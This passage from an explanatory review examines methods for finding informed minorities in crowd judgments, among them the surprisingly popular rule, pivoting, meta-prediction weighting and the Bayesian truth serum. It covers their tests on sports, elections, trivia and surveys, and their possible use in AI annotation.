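Lee, Danileiko and Vi ran the first test of the rule on future events, using all 256 regular-season National Football League (NFL) games in 2017. Each week 100 online workers picked the winners, rated their confidence and estimated how many others would agree. The main analysis used only those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the NFL, between 12 and 33 people a week. The researchers chose this group after seeing how accurate each level of self-rated knowledge had been. With all 100 participants, the rule did much worse.

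*Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* reported in 2018 that the rule had picked 174 winners, slightly more than a majority vote of the same people. Because of a coding error, some of the analyses had used the wrong predictions and confidence ratings. Its corrigendum lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the majority vote's 172.5, which counts each tied vote as half a correct pick.

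A single vote can decide whether the surprisingly popular rule overturns a majority. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, only 22% of the group picked the Browns, but the average prediction was that 20% would, so the rule selected the Browns. The Steelers won. In a group of 18, the average size that season, 22% is four people. If one of them had switched to the Steelers, the Browns' share would have dropped to 17%, and the rule would almost certainly have selected the Steelers. The rule correctly overturned the majority when the Seattle Seahawks beat the Philadelphia Eagles, a game in which 42% picked the Seahawks and the average prediction was 34%.

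Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies and registered their plans in advance. They quizzed people on their knowledge and also asked them to rate it. The first study covered 216 NFL games in 2018, with predictions from 205 psychology students. In the second, 309 online workers forecast 110 races in that year's American midterm elections. The third covered 465 professional basketball games, with predictions from 111 people, many of them from online forums about basketball and sports betting.

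| Group | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, tested experts | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all respondents | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, tested experts | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, all respondents | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

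Among all students in the football sample, the rule did worse than both majority voting and the average individual, who was right 52.8% of the time. Among those in the top fifth on the football quiz, it did slightly better than majority voting. Only six students called themselves extremely knowledgeable, too few to analyse. The whole basketball sample counts as knowledgeable, since its members averaged 12.6 out of 19 on a quiz where ordinary students and online workers scored below 4.

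Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best with people whose expertise a test has confirmed. This is plausible, because someone who follows a sport closely probably also knows what other followers think. But the rule's advantage over the majority was 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games, and they describe their findings as inconclusive. The basketball study also departed from the registered plan to analyse experts separately. FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting website, beat the rule in all three studies.

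The poor result for self-rated experts in the elections may be due more to their small number than to overconfidence. There were 32 of them, and each forecast 25 of the 110 races, so each race received about seven forecasts, compared with about 26 from the tested experts. With seven voters, one person changing sides moves the actual share by 14 points.

Studies of this kind need many questions to detect a real advantage. Even in Prelec and colleagues' simulations of ideal respondents, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 40% of studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents. A single result from a short list of questions, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the rule.

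### Rescued minorities and overruled majorities

Overall accuracy combines the rescue rate (the share of wrong majorities that the rule overturns) and the false-override rate (the share of correct majorities that it overturns). Anyone looking for an informed minority needs to see the two rates separately, because a method could match the accuracy of majority voting either by never disagreeing with the majority or by correcting forty mistakes and introducing forty new ones.

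The corrected football results come close to the second case.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 129 games | 41 games |
| Rule wrong | 39 games | 47 games |

The rule overruled the majority in 39 of the 168 games where the majority was right, a false-override rate of 23%. The majority was wrong in 79 games, and the vote was tied in another nine. The published counts don't show how the rule did on the ties, so it corrected somewhere between 32 and 41 of the 79 wrong majorities, or 41% to 52%.

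The rule was therefore about twice as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one, but there were about twice as many right majorities, so the gains and losses cancelled out. It overturned between 71 and 80 majorities and was right in 45% to 51% of those games. Overturning majorities at random would have been right only 32% of the time, so the predictions may have added some information. Part of the difference could come from close votes, though, because they are easier to overturn and their majorities are probably less reliable.

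If each of those disagreements had been a coin toss, it would not have been unusual for the rule to finish eight or nine games ahead of the majority or behind it. The advantages that Rutchick and colleagues found among knowledgeable groups were all smaller than that, so they could be due to luck.

Whether the rule improves on majority voting depends on how often the majority is right to begin with. If it is right on a share m of the questions, the rule does better only when

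rescue rate × (1 − m) > false-override rate × m.

Suppose the majority is right 90% of the time, and the rule picks the minority's answer in half of the cases where the minority is right. The rule must then overrule fewer than about 5.6% of correct majorities to gain more right answers than it loses. At a rate of 23%, as in the football study, it would lose far more than it gained.

State capitals are more favourable on both counts. The rule gave one wrong answer among the 17 states where the majority was always right, which must be a false override. Its other six errors were among the 33 states where the majority was wrong 24 times and right nine times, but the totals don't show whether the majority was right or wrong in those six. If it was wrong in all six, the rule overruled one of 26 correct majorities and sided with 18 of 24 correct minorities. If it was right in all six, the rule overruled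 seven correct majorities and sided with all 24 correct minorities. At least 77% of the rule's disagreements with the majority were therefore corrections.

For the science statements, we can tell from the totals only that the rule chose the correct answer in at least 34 of the 114 cases where the minority was right, and that it rejected the majority's answer at least once when the majority was right. Prelec and colleagues published net percentages, so we can't calculate from them how often either outcome occurred.

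An upset in sport can make an uninformed minority look informed. If a team has a 30% chance of winning, the people who pick it will be right three times in ten without knowing anything special. The favourite is still the best pick on the available evidence. Some of the football rescues were probably luck, and some of the false overrides may have been sensible picks that lost.

### Minorities that are wrong and know they are few

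MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes Prelec's rough summary of the argument: "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". But these people can also be wrong, like a loyal fan who picks a weak team every week knowing that few others will, or someone who believes a little-known false rumour and expects few others to believe it.

A little algebra shows when the rule will select a false belief of this kind. Suppose a share s of respondents hold it. They expect a share h to agree with them, and everyone else expects a share o to hold it. The rule selects the false belief if

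s × h + (1 − s) × o < s.

Suppose 10% of respondents hold the false belief. If they wrongly predict that half of all respondents agree with them, the rule selects their answer only when everyone else's average guess is below 5.6%. If they realise how few they are and predict 5%, the rule selects it whenever the others' average guess is below 10.6%. Knowing that they are few roughly doubles the range of guesses for which the rule selects the false belief.

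The average prediction still depends mostly on the other 90% of respondents. If they guess that 7% of people hold the belief, the self-aware believers' answer wins, and if they guess 12%, it loses. Obscure mistakes are therefore more dangerous than famous ones. Most people have heard that some others believe the Moon landings were faked, and may well overestimate how many do. They are more likely to underestimate how many people hold a misconception they have never come across.

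Some evidence suggests that people who answer correctly also tend to be better at predicting what others think. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues measured how well each person predicted the average probability that others would give to a statement. On state capitals, each additional percentage point of accuracy in that prediction was associated with a chance of answering correctly that was about 0.8 points higher. The link was weaker, at about 0.6 points, for states where the largest city is not the capital. On science statements, it fell from 0.85 points at the easiest level to 0.57 at the hardest. These are averages over many people and questions, so particular groups could still be wrong about the facts and right about what others think.

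In the football study, picks tended to be more accurate when the gap between actual and predicted support was larger. An analyst could therefore require a gap of, say, ten points before overturning a majority. That threshold would have kept the correct verdict on the Steelers but lost the correct one on the Seahawks, whose gap was eight points. It also wouldn't prevent every error, since a false rumour can have a wide gap too.

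When someone can check the answers, it is safer to use the rule to choose which questions to check than to decide the answers. In the football season, the majority was wrong in 32% of the games with a clear majority, but in 45% to 51% of those where the rule disagreed with it. On state capitals, the majority was wrong 48% of the time overall and at least 77% of the time when the rule disagreed with it.

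## How else can people's predictions of one another be used?

For questions with two answers, the surprisingly popular rule uses only the average of people's predictions. Later methods use more of the information in the predictions, for example by comparing each person's prediction with their own answer. In several of these methods, people also give probabilities or other numbers instead of votes, so the result includes an estimate as well as a winning answer.

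### Giving more weight to people who expect to differ

Martinie and colleagues ask each person for the probability that a statement is true and for a meta-prediction of the average probability that others will give. They then weight each person's forecast by the gap between the two numbers:

weight of person i = |forecastᵢ − meta-predictionᵢ| / (sum of these gaps over everyone).

Someone with no private evidence has no reason to expect others to differ from them in either direction, so their gap is zero. The gap grows as private evidence moves a person away from the common prior. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, people with signal a (90% of the crowd in world A and 60% in world B) put the probability of world A at 60%, and people with signal b put it at 20%. The average forecast for A is therefore 56% in world A and 44% in world B. Ideal respondents with signal a predict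 an average of 51.2%, which is 8.8 points below their own forecast. Those with signal b predict 46.4%, which is 26.4 points above theirs. Signal b moved people 30 points from the prior and signal a moved them 10, so people with signal b get three times the weight.

The weights lower the crowd's forecast for A in both worlds. This improves the forecast if B is the actual world, where it falls from 44% to 33%, but worsens it if A is, where it falls from 56% to 50%. Averaged over both worlds, the squared error falls only slightly, from 0.194 to 0.181. Martinie and colleagues acknowledge that their method should help over many questions but may not help on a particular one.

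They tested it on the 500 science statements described earlier. Because crowd averages tend to be too cautious, they also moved the results away from 50% with the formula p^2.5 / (p^2.5 + (1 − p)^2.5), which turns 70% into 89%. On a scale where 100 is a perfect score, the weighted forecast scored 6.2 points higher than a plain average with the same adjustment. The advantage was about nine points on the hardest statements, with no reliable difference on the easiest. The weighted forecast also had no significant advantage on a set of college basketball games, perhaps because the crowd contained no experts.

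The same team's *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* adapts the surprisingly popular rule to use people's confidence. In theory, this version, unlike the original, always gives more weight to people with more informative evidence. It outperformed the original on 500 problems, and people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on its decisions.

### Moving the average away from shared information

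Palley and Soll proposed pivoting in 2019 as a way to deal with evidence that everyone has seen. An average counts this evidence once per person, so adding more people does not remove any error in it.

Suppose a coin lands heads half the time. Everyone sees the same ten tosses, seven of them heads, and each person also sees ten private tosses. Someone who trusts both samples equally will forecast a chance of heads halfway between 70% and the share of heads in their private sample. The private samples average 50%, so the average forecast is 60%. When people predict the average forecast, they know everyone saw the 70% sample, and they use their own forecast as their best guess of other people's private samples. The average meta-prediction is therefore halfway between 70% and 60%, or 65%.

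The meta-predictions are closer to the shared evidence than the forecasts are, which tells the analyst which way to move:

pivoted estimate = average forecast + k × (average forecast − average meta-prediction).

The simplest version, minimal pivoting, sets k to 1 and gives 60 − 5 = 55%. The ideal k is 1/(p × w), where p is the share of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here everyone has private evidence and gives it half the weight, so k is 2 and the estimate is exactly 50%. If only half the crowd had private tosses, the ideal k would be 4. The analyst normally doesn't know p or w.

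*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) recommends always setting k to 2. Since p and w can't exceed 1, the ideal k is at least 1, so moving by two gaps never overshoots the ideal estimate by more than the plain average misses it. Rilling proves that, if the model holds and the crowd is large, 2 is the largest fixed k whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain average.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve existing data sets covering calorie counts, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games and the science statements. Minimal pivoting had a lower error than the plain average on all twelve, and setting k to 2 lowered it further on most. The size of the gain varied widely. With k set to 2, the typical error fell by 30% for coins when everyone had private tosses, by 9% for calories, and by less than 1% for an early round of the basketball tournament.

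### The surprising overshoot method

Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, starts from the same two replies but uses the whole spread of forecasts:

1. Calculate the average forecast.
2. Find the share of people whose meta-prediction is above that average.
3. Pick the forecast that this same share of people's forecasts exceed.

In the coin example, the average forecast is 60%. A person's meta-prediction is halfway between 70% and their own forecast, so it exceeds 60% exactly when their forecast exceeds 50%. In a large crowd, this is true of the roughly 83% of people who see at least four heads in their private tosses. The method therefore picks the forecast that 83% of people exceed, which is 50%, the true value.

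Only 38% of people's forecasts are above the average of 60%, compared with 83% of their meta-predictions. If the shared evidence had been accurate, these percentages would have been equal. Peker calls the difference an "overshoot surprise". Its direction shows whether the average is too high or too low.

The result is always a forecast that someone in the crowd gave. This prevents impossible values, such as a probability above 100%, but it also means the method needs a large enough crowd with varied enough forecasts. Peker tested it on 48 coins, each with 101 to 125 forecasters. It had the lowest average error in samples of more than 30 people. In large samples, its error was typically about 7% lower than with minimal pivoting and 25% lower than with Martinie and colleagues' weights, although the advantage over pivoting could be due to chance. On state capitals and science statements, it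 did best relative to the other methods where people disagreed most. For very small groups, Peker suggests a simple average or minimal pivoting instead.

### Choosing the side that predicts others better

In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang and colleagues based a method for questions with two answers on the link between being right and predicting others well. The analyst groups people by their answer, averages each side's meta-predictions, and picks the side whose average is closer to the crowd's actual average forecast.

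In one example, four people think a statement is true and two think it is false. The average probability across all six is 60%. The four predicted that this average would be 75% and the two predicted 55%, so the method selects "false".

The table shows the number of wrong answers on the capitals and science questions. "Knowledge weighting", a method by Palley and Satopää, weights people so that the weighted crowd predicts the average forecast as accurately as possible.

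| Method | Capitals (50 questions) | Science (500 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 23 | 126 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 7 | 81 |
| Side that predicts others better | 2 | 79 |

The new method made the fewest errors on both sets, but on the 500 science statements it made only two fewer than the surprisingly popular rule.

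Zhang and colleagues prove that the method will find the right answer whenever the people who are right also tend to predict others better. This is close to assuming the conclusion, which is that the better predictors are right. The proof also concerns the average error of individuals, while the procedure measures the error of each side's average prediction. These can differ because large individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

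In an experiment with about 800 people, Zhang and colleagues told some participants which side had predicted others better. These participants improved their estimates more than those told the majority's view or which side was more confident. They also improved more than a group who got the same recommendations but believed they came from a coin toss, so people seem to accept good prediction of others as a sign of knowledge.

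### Ranking answers by who can anticipate whom

The methods so far need numerical forecasts or a list of possible answers. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2022) instead ask people an open question and then ask what others might answer. Respondents can name several answers or none, and don't have to estimate percentages.

One of their questions was how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The most common answer was 3, which 134 people gave, because the large circle's circumference is three times the small one's. Only 16 people gave the correct answer, 4. Rolling along the edge accounts for three turns, and travelling around the large circle adds another.

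Part of the data is below. Each row shows how often people who gave one answer expected others to give another.

| Answer given | People | Expected 3 | Expected 4 | Expected 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | – | 0 |
| 3 | 134 | – | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 | 0 | – |

The entry missing from the first row is the most important. In 11 cases, people who answered 4 expected others to answer 3. People who answered 3 expected others to answer 4 in only four cases, although eight times as many people answered 3 as answered 4.

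Kong and colleagues assume that better reasoners can anticipate the answers of weaker ones, but not the reverse. Someone who works out the answer 4 has probably thought of 3 along the way. The algorithm scores every possible ranking of the answers. For each pair of answers in a ranking, it counts how often supporters of the higher-ranked answer predicted the lower-ranked one, and squares that count. It then adds up the squares and picks the ranking with the largest total. For 4 and 3 alone, ranking 4 first scores 11² = 121, and ranking 3 first scores 4² = 16. The full ranking also puts 4 first.

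The method compares counts rather than percentages, so a few chance predictions from the majority can outweigh those of a very small minority. If only three people had answered 4 and all of them had expected 3, the four predictions from the majority would have outweighed theirs. The team also discards any answer given by 3% of respondents or fewer, which could remove an informed minority before the analysis starts.

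Across 152 questions, the top-ranked answer was correct 134 times and the most common answer 116 times, so the method halved the number of errors. It did better than the most common answer on mathematics, general knowledge and the board game Go, but on the pronunciation of Chinese characters it got only two more questions right. The data fitted the model better on questions where the method was correct, so a poor fit can be a sign that the top-ranked answer is wrong.

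Kong and colleagues also asked a class why bar chairs are high. The most common answer was that the bar counter is high, but the method ranked "better eye contact with people who stand" first. The question had no answer key, and the researchers left it out of their accuracy figures. The result does not show that the eye-contact answer is better. People can also predict an answer because they hear it often, without having reasoned further than those who give it.

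### Rankings and how much data they need

AI developers often ask annotators to rank several responses. If they also collected predictions, they could apply the ranking method of Hosseini and colleagues, which compares items two at a time.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested simpler questions than full rankings. They asked people for either their top item or a full ranking, and for a prediction of others' answers in either form. More detailed predictions made the results more accurate. Asking for a personal favourite and a full predicted ranking worked better than asking for a full personal ranking and a predicted favourite, and took about as long. If annotators have time for only one detailed answer, it may be better to ask for a detailed prediction.

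*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) handles longer lists by splitting 36 items into 12 overlapping sets of five. Its best method corrects the order within each set and then merges the sets with an ordinary voting rule. In a study of 432 people, this method recovered the true order of countries, films and paintings better than standard voting rules. Asking respondents to choose two of the five items and predict which pair other people would choose worked about as well as asking for full rankings.

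Each set received 16 responses in each question format, so ranking 36 items took 192 responses, each with a prediction. The earlier study used 20 responses for every set of four. The InstructGPT team usually collected only one label per comparison. A developer can't identify a surprisingly popular order from a single annotator's ranking and prediction, so they would need to pay many more people to judge each prompt.

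Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, derive a number of responses that is enough to recover the true ranking of all the items with high probability. This number grows at least as fast as the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four items and 362,880 for nine. Under additional assumptions, the number for the pairwise version grows only with the square of the number of items.

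In both experiments, the researchers also made the task easier by using the answer key to choose items exactly six places apart in the true ranking. Developers could not do the same with two chatbot responses to a prompt, because nobody knows their true order beforehand. The responses may also be much closer in quality.

### What each method asks and assumes

The last column of the table shows whether the tests described above included any question without a correct answer.

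| Method | What each person provides | Assumption about expertise | Question without a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the gap | A probability and a predicted average | Better evidence moves people further from the common prior | No |
| Pivoting | An estimate and a predicted average | Some people have independent private evidence | No |
| Surprising overshoot | An estimate and a predicted average | As for pivoting, with a large crowd and varied forecasts | No |
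| Choosing the better predictors | A probability and a predicted average | People who are right predict others better | No |
| Thinking hierarchy | An answer and other people's likely answers | Better reasoners anticipate weaker ones, but not the reverse | One, not scored |
| Surprisingly popular ranking | A ranking or selection and a prediction of others' | Votes for the true order are more common than predicted | No |

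The confidence-based rule in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* likewise has its reported accuracy from problems with known answers.

These differences matter when a minority is wrong but knows that it is small. Suppose 10% of people put the probability of a false rumour at 90%, but predict that the crowd's average will be only 10%. Everyone else puts the probability at 5% and predicts an average of 5%. The actual average is 13.5%.

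| Method | Estimated probability that the rumour is true |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.5% |
| Minimal pivoting | 21.5% |
| Pivoting with k = 2 | 29.5% |
| Weighting by the gap | 90% |
| Surprising overshoot | 90% |
| Choosing the better predictors | 90% |

Pivoting limits the damage because it moves the average by a fixed multiple of a small gap. The last three methods adopt the believers' forecast completely. The first of these gives the majority no weight because the majority's forecasts match its predictions exactly. Surprising overshoot picks the highest forecast because nobody's meta-prediction is above the actual average. The believers' predictions of the average were also off by only 3.5 points, compared with 8.5 for everyone else.

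If the rumour were instead a real danger that only 10% of people had heard about, the replies could be identical. The three methods that fail here would then be the most accurate, and pivoting would still put the probability of the danger below 30%.

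## Do truth serums make people report unpopular views honestly?

The methods described so far take people's replies as given and try to work out which answer is correct. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, instead pays respondents so that each can expect to earn most by saying what they really think. Prelec designed it for opinions, tastes and past behaviour that nobody else can check. Honest answers can still be wrong. Most of the people who said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania presumably believed it. But honesty matters because no method can find an informed minority whose members hide what they think.

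Annotators can have reasons to hide unpopular views. The InstructGPT team screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, so someone with unusual opinions might have done better by guessing what the researchers thought. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that paying people for matching the most common answer also tempts anyone who suspects they are in the minority to hide their view.

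### How the score works

Each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of people will pick each answer. The first part of the score, called the information score, depends on the answer they picked. For answer k it is

ln(xₖ / yₖ),

where xₖ is the share of respondents who picked k and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. (To find the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them together and take the nth root. It is slightly lower than the ordinary average when the numbers differ.) An answer scores above zero if it is more common than predicted. The surprisingly popular rule makes almost the same comparison, but uses it to choose one answer for the group instead of to pay individuals.

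The second part rewards accurate meta-predictions. If a respondent predicted a share pⱼ for each answer j, it is

α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The researcher chooses the weight α. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) set α to 1 in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, which makes the respondents' scores add up to zero.

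Suppose a survey asks whether a certain phrase is offensive. Before considering their own reactions, all respondents think it equally likely that the phrase offends 40% or 20% of people. Those who are offended take their reaction as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, they think the higher figure is 67% likely and predict that 33.3% of people will answer "offensive". The others think the higher figure is 43% likely and predict 28.6%.

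If the true figure is 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions for "offensive" is 30.39%. Someone who answered "offensive" gets an information score of ln(40/30.39) = 0.275. They lose 0.010 because their prediction was slightly off, which leaves a total of 0.265. Someone who answered "not offensive" gets −0.177 in total. The combined gains of the 40% equal the combined losses of the 60%.

### Why a minority has no reason to conform

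The offended people in this example know that they are in the minority, because even the higher figure is below half. If the researcher paid for agreement with the majority, offended people would do best by answering "not offensive". The table shows the information scores they can expect from the serum if everyone else answers honestly.

| Answer | If 40% are offended | If 20% are offended |
|---|---|---|
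| "Offensive" | +0.27 | −0.39 |
| "Not offensive" | −0.15 | +0.13 |

An offended person thinks the first column is twice as likely as the second. They expect to gain 0.05 on average by answering honestly and to lose 0.06 by lying. Someone who isn't offended expects to gain 0.01 by answering honestly and to lose 0.10 by lying. Both therefore expect to do best by answering honestly, even though their honest answers differ.

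Weaver and Prelec explain the intuition with a survey about tax cheating. People who have exaggerated their deductions think cheating is more common than other people do, and they know that others will give lower estimates. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low and "yes" to be surprisingly common. People who haven't cheated expect "no" to be surprisingly common.

The general proof depends on what one respondent would learn from another's answer. Suppose again that 40% are offended. If an offended respondent learned that one more randomly chosen person was offended, they would raise their probability that the share is 40% from 67% to 80%, a factor of 1.2. A respondent who wasn't offended would raise theirs from 43% to 60%, a factor of 1.4. Each factor equals the actual share divided by that respondent's prediction, 40/33.3 and 40/28.6. The information score is the average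 of the logarithms of these factors over all respondents.

Choosing an answer is therefore like choosing how to shift other people's beliefs about the population, for a reward that depends on how accurate those beliefs become. Forecasters rewarded by a logarithmic score do best by reporting their real probabilities. For the same reason, a respondent does best by answering honestly, because the honest answer would lead others to beliefs the respondent considers accurate. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to the training of language models, restates Prelec's result.

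Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But honesty can score worse when others exaggerate, as it did in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. One group had a cash incentive to exaggerate what they knew and was not paid by the serum. When the researchers scored this group's answers with the serum anyway, false claims to recognise invented names averaged +0.23 and honest denials +0.08. The serum rewards answers that are more common than people predict, and exaggeration becomes one of them when enough people exaggerate and others don't expect it.

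### When honesty stops paying

The proof assumes a common prior, a large sample and respondents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also implies that people with the same opinion will make the same predictions, but Weaver and Prelec concede that this doesn't happen in real surveys.

For unpopular views, the most important assumption is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the example, an offended person does better by being honest only if they think the 40% figure is at least 55% likely. Someone who ignored their own reaction and stayed at 50%, or who considered themselves unusual, would do better by answering "not offensive". *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) warns that people with idiosyncratic tastes or particular political views may expect others to disagree with them, and that people asked about shameful behaviour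 tend to underestimate how many others do it too.

The reward for honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how common each view is. If a well-known poll had shown that 30% of people find the phrase offensive, everyone would predict 30% and both answers would score about zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* lists this as one of two limits that Prelec identified. The other arises when respondents give the same answer for different reasons.

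Even when the assumptions hold, the reward for honesty can be small. An offended person in the example expects to score 0.11 points more by being honest than by lying. That is worth about 16 cents at $1.50 a point, the rate in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. This may be enough to make someone read a question carefully, but it is not much compensation for admitting something embarrassing.

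### Bayesian markets

The serum's payments are hard to explain, and *Eliciting health beliefs* notes that predicting everyone's answers adds to respondents' mental effort. Baillon proposed a simpler method for yes-or-no questions, in which people bet instead of stating a prediction.

Everyone answers the question, and the researcher then draws a price at random. People who answered "yes" may buy an asset at that price, and people who answered "no" may sell it. The asset is worth the share of respondents who answered "yes". All trades are with the researcher, who sells to the "yes" side only if most of the "no" side wants to sell at that price, and buys from the "no" side only if most of the "yes" side wants to buy.

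In the example, offended people expect the asset to be worth 33.3% and the others expect 28.6%, so both sides want to trade at a price of 31%. An offended person who answered "not offensive" could only sell, and would want to sell only above 33.3%. At those prices the honest offended people refuse to buy, so the researcher cancels the trade and the liar earns nothing.

The payment is easy to check, and if everyone gives the same answer, nobody trades or earns anything. But Baillon's proof uses prices drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, and in this example only one price in 21 would lead to a trade. Even if the asset paid $10 at a value of 100%, an honest respondent would expect to earn about one cent. The researcher can draw prices more often from the range where trade is likely, although that requires some idea of what people believe.

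Baillon and Xu simplify the bet further. In their example, a call-centre customer bets on whether the employee they spoke to has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee chosen at random. In an experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024), in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, found that a market of this type motivated people to acquire costly information before answering. This is evidence about effort, not about willingness to admit an unpopular view.

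### Claims to recognise invented things

To test the serum, researchers need questions that let them detect dishonesty without knowing what each person thinks. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, terms and products they recognised, and invented a third of the items. In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. The researchers told some of them that the third of participants with the highest serum scores would win $25. They asked the rest to be honest and told them that a random third would win it. Half of each group also got ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 students judged 60 items. The serum groups saw what each answer had earned right after giving it, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents.

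The table shows how often people claimed to recognise the invented items.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary payment and bonus for claims | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus for claims | 14% | 16% |

The serum had little effect on claims to recognise real items, so people were not simply answering "no" more often. In another experiment, with 70 participants and a bonus for claiming to recognise items, people paid according to the serum claimed to recognise 21% of invented items, while people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52%.

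In the second experiment, over half of the serum group still claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to recognise a non-existent third *Sister Act* film. Weaver and Prelec think that many of these people honestly mistook the items for real ones with similar names. Paying people to be honest cannot correct such mistakes.

Their last experiment tested something closer to an opinion that is awkward to admit. Participants voted on whether to give $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency. In a binding vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. Using the serum to pay participants for their hypothetical votes lowered the figure to 47%. This is encouraging because voting against a good cause may be embarrassing, but the experiment had only 114 people in four groups.

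Frank and colleagues used much larger samples. They asked about 3,850 online workers to flip a coin five times and paid them one cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails, while the truth serum group, who were told that the third of them with the best honesty scores would win 50 cents, reported 47%. About 3,000 other workers reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. The serum again brought the results closer to what honest reports would have shown, but not all the way.

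In all these tests, every participant was tempted in the same direction, and the researchers knew roughly what honest answers would look like. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the serum might work differently on a politically divisive question, where Democrats and Republicans would be biased in opposite directions.

### Opinions people might prefer to hide

The evidence is much weaker for opinions. *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) applied the serum to seven questions from philosophy surveys, on subjects such as torture and free will. The serum changed the pattern of answers on four of them, but these changes were not necessarily improvements, since nobody knows the true distribution of opinions on torture. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen) repeated the study with 706 people as a registered report,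 meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The serum group did not differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven questions. However, one question narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007), and the study was too small to rule out minor effects.

Schoenegger and Verheyen also included one group that could win the same bonus without the serum's instructions and another that made predictions without any bonus. In an unplanned comparison, people who predicted others' answers alongside their own differed from the control group on one question. If this effect is real, it matters for every method that relies on such predictions, because asking for them could change the opinions the researcher wants to measure. But the evidence is slight, and stricter tests found no significant difference between any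 two groups.

*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), another registered report, tested the serum directly on unpopular views. Neville and Williams asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people". In two of the three groups, the half with the highest serum scores would win a 50p bonus for each part of the survey. One of these groups got its first bonus midway, to show that the researchers would pay. Neville and Williams expected the serum to make people admit to more of these views.

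The serum instead lowered agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 in the control group, 23.1 in the ordinary serum group and 22.9 in the group with the early bonus. The difference of about two points is modest, roughly a third of the typical spread between individuals, but too large to put down to chance. All three groups made predictions and received the same basic pay, so the serum's instructions and bonus must have caused the difference.

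Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who learned that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness may have become more anxious to make a good impression. Alternatively, the serum may have worked, and the researchers may have been wrong to assume that agreement was the embarrassing answer. For example, young people may agree without much thought that younger workers are more productive, then reject the idea on reflection. The serum changed people's answers, but the study had no independent measure of what participants believed, so we can't tell which explanation is right or which group was more honest.

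### Is it the scoring or the promise?

Participants in these experiments did not know the formula. The researchers usually told them that a method developed at MIT and published in *Science* could reward or detect truthful answers. If people see no scores until the survey is over, the scoring can affect their answers only through what they believe about it.

The coin-flip experiment is the clearest case. Its participants saw no scores while they reported their flips. The formula also wouldn't have rewarded honesty if everyone had been honest, since a person's own coin toss gives no information about other people's. Everyone would have predicted 50% heads, both answers would have scored about zero, and the extra cent for reporting heads would have made lying more profitable. The announcement and the prospect of a bonus must have produced the improvement. Frank and colleagues suggest that "the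 threat of an angry god" might work as well.

Frank and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the scoring by showing some participants the current score of each option before they chose. In the dice experiment, this group's reports of individual rolls looked slightly more honest than those of people who saw no scores, but the difference was not significant. In a third experiment, participants chose their own pay for a quiz, from ten cents to a dollar. Showing the scores changed their choices considerably, with many more people asking for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues regard this as better information, but people who can see which answer scores highest may choose it whatever they think.

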